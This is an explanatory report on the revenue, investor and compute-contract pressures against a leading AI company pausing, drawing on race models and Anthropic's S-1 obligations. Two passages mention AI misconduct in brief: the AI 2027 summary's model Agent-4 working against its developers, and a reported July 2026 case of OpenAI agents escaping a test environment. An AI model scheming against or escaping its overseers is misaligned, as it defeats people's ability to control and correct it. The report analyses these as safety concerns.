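# Revenue, investor and talent pressures against a frontier AI leader pausing

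## What a lead is and what pausing would mean

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier companies, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms trail them by margins that vary with the test. Under one proposal for developing advanced AI safely, the lead-then-slow plan, the leading company would use its head start to slow down and work on safety, then speed up again before a rival overtakes it. A company that slows down still has bills, owners, employees and customers, and each of these can make slowing down harder. How much harder depends on the size of the head start and on what the company stops doing.

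A pause would put the most financial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling their models and have no other business to support them. Businesses and software developers pay for the text their programs send to and receive from a model, measured in tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of the model by a firm that tests and ranks AI systems. Individuals and offices more often pay a flat monthly subscription for a chat assistant or a coding tool. Google DeepMind sells in both ways too, but Google's advertising and cloud businesses could support it through a long period without new AI sales. Meta's laboratory has similar support from its parent company. The six largest Chinese firms earn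 about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, and part of that comes indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

### Measuring a lead

A lead is the time, in months, that the nearest rival would need to match the leader's current best model. That time can't be observed yet, so analysts measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best one today. The two numbers are equal if the rival makes the remaining progress as fast as the leader did. The rival may go faster if it can copy published methods, or slower if it is short of chips.

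Raschka (2026) used this look-back method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through a company's own service. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot. It scored 337 on a scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and falls only when a rival releases a better model, so a single figure is hard to interpret without its date.

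Epoch AI offers a second method. It combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI found. A gap in points then converts into time:

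months behind = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ 14

In late April 2026, for example, Epoch AI's published scores were 159.35 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 156.63 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.18 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Google was thus about 2.3 months behind OpenAI, and Anthropic was about 2.7 months behind. The scores' uncertainty ranges are about ten points wide and overlap heavily, so even the order of the three companies was in doubt.

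Analysts have also measured gaps in narrower skills and between countries. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer security, and Epoch AI compared Chinese with American models since 2023.

| Who is behind whom | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic behind OpenAI, April 2026 | 2.3 and 2.7 months | calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
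| Best open-weight model behind best closed model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) behind best closed model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight behind closed models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models in computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) | Epoch AI |

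Late in 2026 the leading companies were probably closer together than they had been in April. On the revised index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Raschka's dates put Kimi about eight weeks behind the frontier on that day, so Google, which scored higher than Kimi, was less than two months behind if both scales rank the models in the same order. In November Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index with 65. The same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of specialist work such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Which company leads therefore depends on what a customer or a safety planner cares about.

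Ordinary users see even less difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI, in fourth place, had 1,481. On this scale, which is also used to rank chess players, a model with a 22-point lead would be expected to win about 53 of 100 comparisons.

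Leads also used to last longer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That median understates how long a company stays ahead, because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same company, as OpenAI's o3 did to o3-pro.

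All of these numbers have errors large enough to matter when a lead is only a few months. At 14 points a year, the average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 would be almost seven months, yet Epoch estimated the lag at four. Scores jump with each release instead of rising smoothly, so a conversion from points to months can be off by about three months. The April estimates for Google and Anthropic may be too long for the same reason. The choice of tests also matters. Artificial Analysis put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 3 points on its old index and 12 on its revised one, after it replaced several tests and moved most of the index to questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier in private, and OpenAI said in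 2026 that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A company's managers may not know whether its true lead is longer or shorter than its public one.

A reasonable estimate is that the company in front at the end of 2026 leads its nearest rival by between a few weeks and three months, and the best model anyone can download by three to seven months.

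### The plan and what it assumes

In the simplest case, a company with a lead of L months can pause for L months before its nearest rival catches up. If it instead continues at a fraction s of its former speed while the rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up after L ÷ (1 − s) months. A three-month lead therefore allows a three-month pause, or six months at half speed. This calculation assumes that the leader can choose its speed and that the rival does not respond, and theorists who model such races question both assumptions.

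OpenAI published an earlier, similar plan in its 2018 Charter. The company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

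This promise binds the company that is behind. The leader can slow down because a rival has withdrawn, but OpenAI made no matching promise about what it would do with a lead of its own. It wrote in the same document that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have any influence. The promise would also do less in today's market than in a two-company race, because when several companies are within a few months of each other, one withdrawal moves the next company into second place.

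OpenAI recognized that money could interfere with its Charter promise to step aside. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later statement of OpenAI's strategy, presented the promise together with the cap the company then placed on shareholders' returns. The cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and release something catastrophic in the process. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

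*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes the decision more fully. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, does AI research faster than the staff can follow, and tests suggest that it is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to the previous model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. DeepCent's own AI speeds up its algorithmic research tenfold, so during a two-month pause it could make about twenty months of progress at the ordinary rate. After a leak to the press, government officials join the company's leaders on an oversight committee, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.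 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point. They think slowing is the better of the two choices, but they do not offer the ending as a roadmap.

OpenBrain cannot decide to slow down on its own, because government officials share in the decision. Those who argue against a slowdown see only two ways to keep the lead, which are sabotaging the Chinese project or reaching a last-minute treaty. Nobody in the debate over Agent-4 mentions revenue, investors or customers, even though the scenario has OpenBrain taking in $35 billion in 2026 and spending $40 billion on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run its models. The order of rivals in the scenario also differs from the one analysts measured in 2026. In the scenario, the Chinese company is the nearest competitor, and in July 2027 the other American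 companies are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. In reality, an American leader's nearest competitor is another American company, which sells to the same customers and hires from the same pool of researchers. If the leader paused alone, that company would take the lead before China gained anything.

The *AI 2027* team has since backed collective action. In July 2026 it recommended an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The team's second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depicts such a deal. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety work. A supplement to that scenario, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, comes closer to the lead-then-slow plan. It condenses a self-described very rough draft of what a responsible frontier company should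 focus on in a "Plan C scenario". The roadmap assumes the leader is willing to act responsibly and covers how it should spend its effort. It does not address a company that would like to act responsibly but cannot afford to.

Many people inside the companies say this second case is the real one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing alone. They are well placed to know, but the claim also suits their employers because it moves responsibility for slowing down to governments. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and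 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The signatories' view is a reason to examine the pressures one at a time, but it can't replace that examination.

### Four kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for at least four different decisions, and they cost money at different times.

In a training halt, a company stops training more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in this way after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. The company's revenue is unaffected until a rival has something better to sell.

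In a release delay, a company withholds a finished model from some or all customers. This hurts revenue immediately, because the company has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the customers it excludes. The delay doesn't necessarily slow the company's research. OpenBrain, for example, keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 off the market for months while both speed up its work, and it keeps its lead over other American companies.

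A company can also limit its own use of a model. The worried researchers at OpenBrain ask for such a limit when they call for an end to all internal use of Agent-4. This would have mattered little a few years ago, but in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Customers would not notice the limit at first, but revenue would suffer later as new products took longer to arrive.

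Finally, a company can move compute and staff from making models more capable to making them safe. Taking chips and people from research reduces revenue only later, but taking chips that were serving customers reduces it immediately because the company has less capacity to sell.

A training halt, a limit on internal use and a transfer of resources all reduce a company's lead in exchange for time to work on safety. A release delay gives up revenue but may leave the lead unchanged, so a company that holds back a product for safety reasons has not necessarily slowed its AI development.

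Four commercial pressures discourage these decisions. Companies commit to computing capacity long before they need it and count on revenue from future models to pay for it. These commitments are often purchase obligations, contracts that require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity. Investors have bought shares at prices that assume fast growth, and some of them have a say in who runs the company. Researchers can leave for a rival if their employer stops the work they came to do, though they can also leave because it refuses to stop. Customers can switch to whichever company has the better model, unless their switching costs (the money, time or quality they would lose by moving) are too high.

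## Why a company that is ahead could slow down, in theory

### The arithmetic of a slow period

The earlier calculation of how long a leader can slow down held the rival's pace fixed, but a rival may also speed up or ease off. Let r be the rival's speed and s the leader's reduced speed, both measured against the leader's ordinary speed of 1. A lead of L months then allows a slow period of T months:

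T = L ÷ (r − s)

If a leader is six months ahead (L = 6) and works at half speed (s = 0.5) while its rival works at ordinary speed (r = 1), the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 12 months. During that year, the leader can spend the other half of its research effort on safety work, which adds up to six months of full effort.

A complete stop would free the same six months of effort in half the time. As long as the rival moves at speed 1, the freed effort equals the lead, whatever speed the leader chooses. But slowing by half gives safety researchers a year instead of six months, which helps with work that extra staff and chips can't speed up, and lets them study newer models as they appear.

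The rival's speed does change the total effort freed. The same slowdown lasts six months and frees three months of effort if the rival speeds up to 1.5, but lasts 24 months and frees 12 if the rival slows to 0.75.

The formula also treats speed as proportional to effort, which is probably too pessimistic. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a company must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. On that assumption, the leader could halve its pace by keeping a quarter of its research compute on capability. Over 12 months, this would free nine months' worth of compute instead of six. Gan chose the fourfold figure for illustration rather than estimating it, but if research compute has any diminishing returns, a partial slowdown frees more compute than the formula implies.

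### A lead large enough to discourage rivals

Economists have studied for decades whether the rival speeds up, eases off or gives up, mostly in races for patents. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* when such a race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. In one of their models, two firms must complete a fixed number of steps to reach an invention, and the first to finish gets the patent. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step cheaply, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

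A firm that falls two or more steps behind gives up. Even if it takes two steps while the leader takes one, it is still behind in the next period. A firm in that position can expect to earn nothing, because the leader will defend its place, so it would lose the money it spent on catching up. Once the follower has quit, the leader moves one step at a time, which is cheaper. In the formula, r is then zero and s is one half, and the leader never loses its lead.

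This is the best support patent economics offers for the lead-then-slow plan, but it is only partial. The leader slows down but never stops, because standing still always earns it less than taking one step. It slows to save money, and the model gives it no reason to spend the savings on safety. It can also slow down only because its rival has already left the race.

When two firms in a patent race are level and near the finish, both take two steps every period. When one is a single step ahead, the leader switches unpredictably between fast and slow periods, and the follower either moves fast or quits. A more valuable patent prolongs the expensive race between level firms but makes no difference once the gap is two steps.

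Frontier AI resembles the close race, since the leader is probably three months ahead at most. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower keeps competing when it has a real chance of overtaking, either through a lucky breakthrough or through progress that the leader notices too late. Both are possible in AI, because research results are hard to predict and unreleased models are mostly hidden from outsiders.

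### Profits from the product already on sale

A company might also slow down because its existing products are already profitable. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist makes $10 billion a year in profit and would make $14 billion with a better product. The invention adds only $4 billion, because the new product replaces the old one. The inventor who licenses it has no existing profits to lose and could collect the full $14 billion in royalties.

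Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow proved that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm does, for minor improvements as well as major ones. The difference is proportionally greatest for minor improvements. This seems to fit AI, where a company often replaces its own model with a slightly better one after a few months.

But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist can invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, in which newcomers can still enter with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. By that definition, the leading AI company is a competitor. If it doesn't replace its own model, another company probably will, and the old profits will disappear anyway.

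Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 article on pre-emptive patenting centers on this threat. Suppose again that the monopolist earns $10 billion a year, and that a newcomer with a rival patent would earn $4 billion and leave the monopolist with $3 billion. The newcomer would pay up to $4 billion a year for the patent, while the monopolist would pay up to $7 billion to stop the newcomer from getting it. The monopolist has more at stake whenever competition lowers the two firms' combined profits below what one firm would earn alone, so it may outspend a newcomer that is better at research.

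Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on the hidden assumption that firms can't sell patents to each other. If they can, a more efficient newcomer always wins the race. The objection is weaker for AI, because much of a frontier company's advantage is unpatented know-how. Arrow explained that such knowledge is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

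In the replacement effect, Arrow's monopolist compares a new product with its old one, whereas in the pre-emption effect, Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist compares having the new product with facing a rival who has it. A frontier company with several rivals a few months behind is in much the same position as Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist. It isn't a monopolist itself, so the amounts at stake are smaller than in the example, but pre-emption is still the better guide to its incentives, and it favours spending more.

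### Racing to the Precipice

None of these patent models includes the danger that makes a slowdown attractive in the first place. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added it in a short model that later writers on AI races often cite. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
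2. Each team chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability q and causes a disaster otherwise.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

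In the simplest case no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same q, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting another team win, is worth q × e, so the gain is εqe/μ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

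q = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the right-hand side is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
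|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams to a race doesn't always make it more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, and winning depends heavily on skill, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The last column of the table bears most directly on the lead-then-slow plan, because in that case the leading team knows how far ahead it is. Call its lead in capability Δ. The team in second place can win only by choosing a safety level below q − Δ, which makes winning worth at most q − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth q × (1 − e). The second team is indifferent when these are equal, which gives the highest safety level the leader can afford:

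q = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise that to 40%. So the leader turns its whole lead into safety, as the plan proposes, but a short lead over a hostile rival provides little safety.

In this model, the teams race once, each makes a single decision about safety, and the winner takes everything. Frontier companies release several AI models a year, earn money while in second place, and can change course when a rival does. These differences make the model a poor guide to how long a slowdown would last, but they don't affect its conclusion about the danger of close and hostile rivals.

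### Models in which companies set their pace

Several models from 2026 use different mechanisms but reach similar conclusions about the effect of the number of companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

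Gan modelled three companies that each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. One company wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its chances. A company that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

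A company deciding whether to slow down weighs what it would lose by waiting another month against the danger it would avoid. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, and a cumulative hazard of 12% corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 of these points, the company's disregard for the harm to its two rivals for another 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. Under a rule that binds all three companies, a reduction of just 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay, because no company would fall behind the others.

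With these numbers, racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the common rule reduces it to 6%. If one company almost stops its research alone, the others cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance falls only to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the *AI 2027* team and adjusted the contest until racing companies spent half their compute on research, so the contest's large role is partly built into the model. With a 25% chance, a racing company's threshold falls from 8.3 points to 1.7, still about seven times the common rule's threshold. All three companies also start at the same level, and each chooses one research share for the whole period. The model therefore shows what a company loses when it alone holds back, but not what it could do with a lead it already has.

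Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closer to that question. Two firms can change their speed at any time, between 0 and a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the smaller rate β. If h summarizes how dangerous racing is, the possible outcomes are:

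| Danger of racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| h between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or restraint can last |
| h above (1 − g)α | Restraint can last, and always racing is no longer stable |

In the middle range, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is 0.1 units of capability ahead and slows to the speed of safety research, 0.5, while the follower races at 1. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, by the formula T = L ÷ (r − s). If the follower then slows down too, the leader was right to slow down. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start.

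The loss is small because the slowdown is brief, but it is enough to make a profit-seeking firm refuse. The leader's willingness to pause also depends on how far behind safety research is. The leader can pause to let it catch up if the gap is small, but if the gap is large, waiting would mean giving up too much growth, so the leader keeps racing even though a pause would be most useful then.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose a company can hide its progress for six months and the agreed safe pace is half speed. By secretly going at full speed, it gains three months on its rival before the rival can react. In the middle range of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if rivals can detect each other's progress soon enough. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), found that when risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If the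 firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps companies hold back. The results differ because companies decide only once in the first model, so information mainly shows close competitors that they are close. In the second, companies can respond to each other repeatedly, so they can also use information to notice and answer a broken promise. Frontier companies are in the second situation, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better to them.

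### How closely the models match frontier AI

The models differ most in whether rivals quit, what companies can see of each other and how much the winner takes.

| Model | Do rivals drop out? | Is progress visible? | Does one winner take the prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, patent race with delayed information | Yes, once two steps behind | After a delay | Yes |
| Arrow | There are none under monopoly | Not considered | The monopolist keeps the market |
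| Gilbert and Newbery | Yes, if the monopolist outspends them | Not central to the argument | Yes, the patent holder |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Three versions | Yes |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Not central to the argument | Not central to the argument | The first to arrive has the advantage |
| Gan | No | Companies can't react to it | Half of the total value goes to one winner |
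| Fudenberg and Koh | No | Yes, or after a delay | No, both keep earning |
| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Not among the leading companies | Released models only | Not so far |

Fudenberg and Koh's version with delayed information fits best. Its main weakness is that it has only two firms, whereas an AI leader that slows down has to worry about several. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to artificial general intelligence, also has only two players but acknowledges that the real race may have many.

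The assumption that a distant follower quits is doubtful for people as well as companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified AI race in which unsafe moves could help them catch up. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move, but being behind mattered too. These findings came from exploratory analyses of a game, so they are weak evidence about how a company's board would behave, but they suggest that a leader can't count on a struggling rival to become more cautious.

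The size of the winner's advantage may matter most, because nobody knows it yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, with a separate term for the winner's advantage. The term ranges from zero, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to a maximum where the loser gets nothing. In Gan's model, halving how much arrival time affects the prize cuts research from 50% of compute to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Gan suggests that arriving early matters less where customers can switch to a later model. If so, easy switching makes a lead easier to lose but also easier to win back, and a company that expects to win its customers back has less to fear from a slowdown.

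All of these models treat a company as a single decision-maker with one aim. Arrow briefly mentions that employees who change firms spread information, but his calculations don't include researchers leaving because their firm has slowed down. In Gan's model, companies use part of their compute to serve customers but don't consider the revenue from those customers when making decisions. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so a firm that pauses in their model keeps its current profits, loses only growth and market position, and has no lenders or suppliers to pay during the pause.

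## Computing capacity bought before the revenue arrives

Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a real frontier company has suppliers to pay. It signs contracts years ahead based on forecast sales growth, so if it pauses partway through, it still owes the payments and may lose the growth meant to cover them.

### Ordering on a forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company already had to decide how much compute it would need in 2027, because data centres take one to two years to build. Buying too little would send customers to competitors, and buying too much could bankrupt the company, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Amodei called the range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty" in the interview, published by DealBook Summit as *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I.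 Bubble ‘Concerns’*. He also suggested that some AI companies were taking on too much risk, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

Amodei said the size of the buffer depends on profit margins. For example, a company with $10 billion in sales might expect tenfold growth and order $50 billion of compute for the following year. If sales reach $100 billion, half is left for everything else. If they grow only fivefold, compute uses all of the revenue. If the company had ordered $80 billion of compute, sales just 20% below forecast would have covered the compute and nothing else. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amodei compared the same two growth rates in February 2026 and said a company goes bankrupt if it grows fivefold instead of tenfold, or if its forecast is a year off.

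Anthropic therefore tries to buy only as much computing capacity as it could still pay for if growth came in at the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company with that financial margin could also use it to slow down deliberately. It couldn't use the same money to cover weak demand, so a pause that coincided with weak demand would be much harder to afford.

In 2026 demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools, Claude Code and Cowork, exceeded the company's forecast and left it scrambling for capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in a single quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic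 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Besides the short-term compute, a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations contributed to the loss.

That experience gives managers a reason to order more computing capacity, and to order it earlier, which raises the fixed payments the company would still owe during a later pause.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase obligations and leases, mostly for compute, in the 10 November version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest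 is due between 2031 and 2045.

If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, as seems likely, $380.9 billion remains for the following three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. That is two-thirds more than in the first year. After 2030 the average drops to about $30 billion a year. If these bills were the only consideration, a pause would be easier to pay for in 2027 than in 2029.

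Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in October, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves, and early reports gave much lower totals than Anthropic later did. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion in signed deals to an estimated $125–150 billion for future capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave its own figure of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it eight days later.

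Much of the disagreement concerns leases. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $671.5 billion in compute contracts but leaves out data-centre leases, because tenants often resell leased space as cloud capacity and the same money could be counted twice. Anthropic's total includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases it had signed but that hadn't begun by 30 September.

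How much a pause would save depends on the terms of the supply contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) set out those terms for the main suppliers.

| Contract | Amount | Period | Must Anthropic pay for unused capacity? | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
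| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Yes | A serious breach, or capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Until the contract ends | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
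| Google's TPU chips, from several suppliers | Estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and other conditions | Not part of the table of obligations in the S-1 |
| Leases not yet begun | Estimated $451.2 billion | Various | Varies | Some allow termination or depend on permits and the landlord's financing |

The three cloud minimums total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year on average. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. AIStockWire classes a larger amount, $441.7 billion, as non-cancelable. There is no exact figure for the unavoidable part because some payments depend on future events.

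Most of the flexibility also comes too late for a near-term pause. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found $213.8 billion in commitments that Anthropic can end or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, but only $4.3 billion of that falls before the end of September 2027. The main exception is the two SpaceX agreements, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027, which would save about $12 billion from June to September, although it may already have excluded some of that from the $70.7 billion because it can cancel.

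On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that its commitments of about $900 billion look less large beside the company's cash and yearly revenue, and that it forecasts its compute needs conservatively, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported (*Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺*, 2026). He is right about the first year, when the payments roughly match current revenue. For 2028 to 2030 his argument depends on growth, which Anthropic told investors it needs in its S-1: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

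### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI hasn't filed an S-1, so outsiders know less about its contracts. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in contracts from suppliers' filings and company announcements, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI can partly cancel its $42.4 billion in contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. The public documents give no cancellation terms for the other $688 billion, so it's unclear how much of that OpenAI could cancel.

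Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives a similar total, $750 billion through 2030. In a presentation prepared in July 2026, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It could drop any of this planned spending that it hasn't yet signed contracts for. In February it had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the February and July figures may cover different things.

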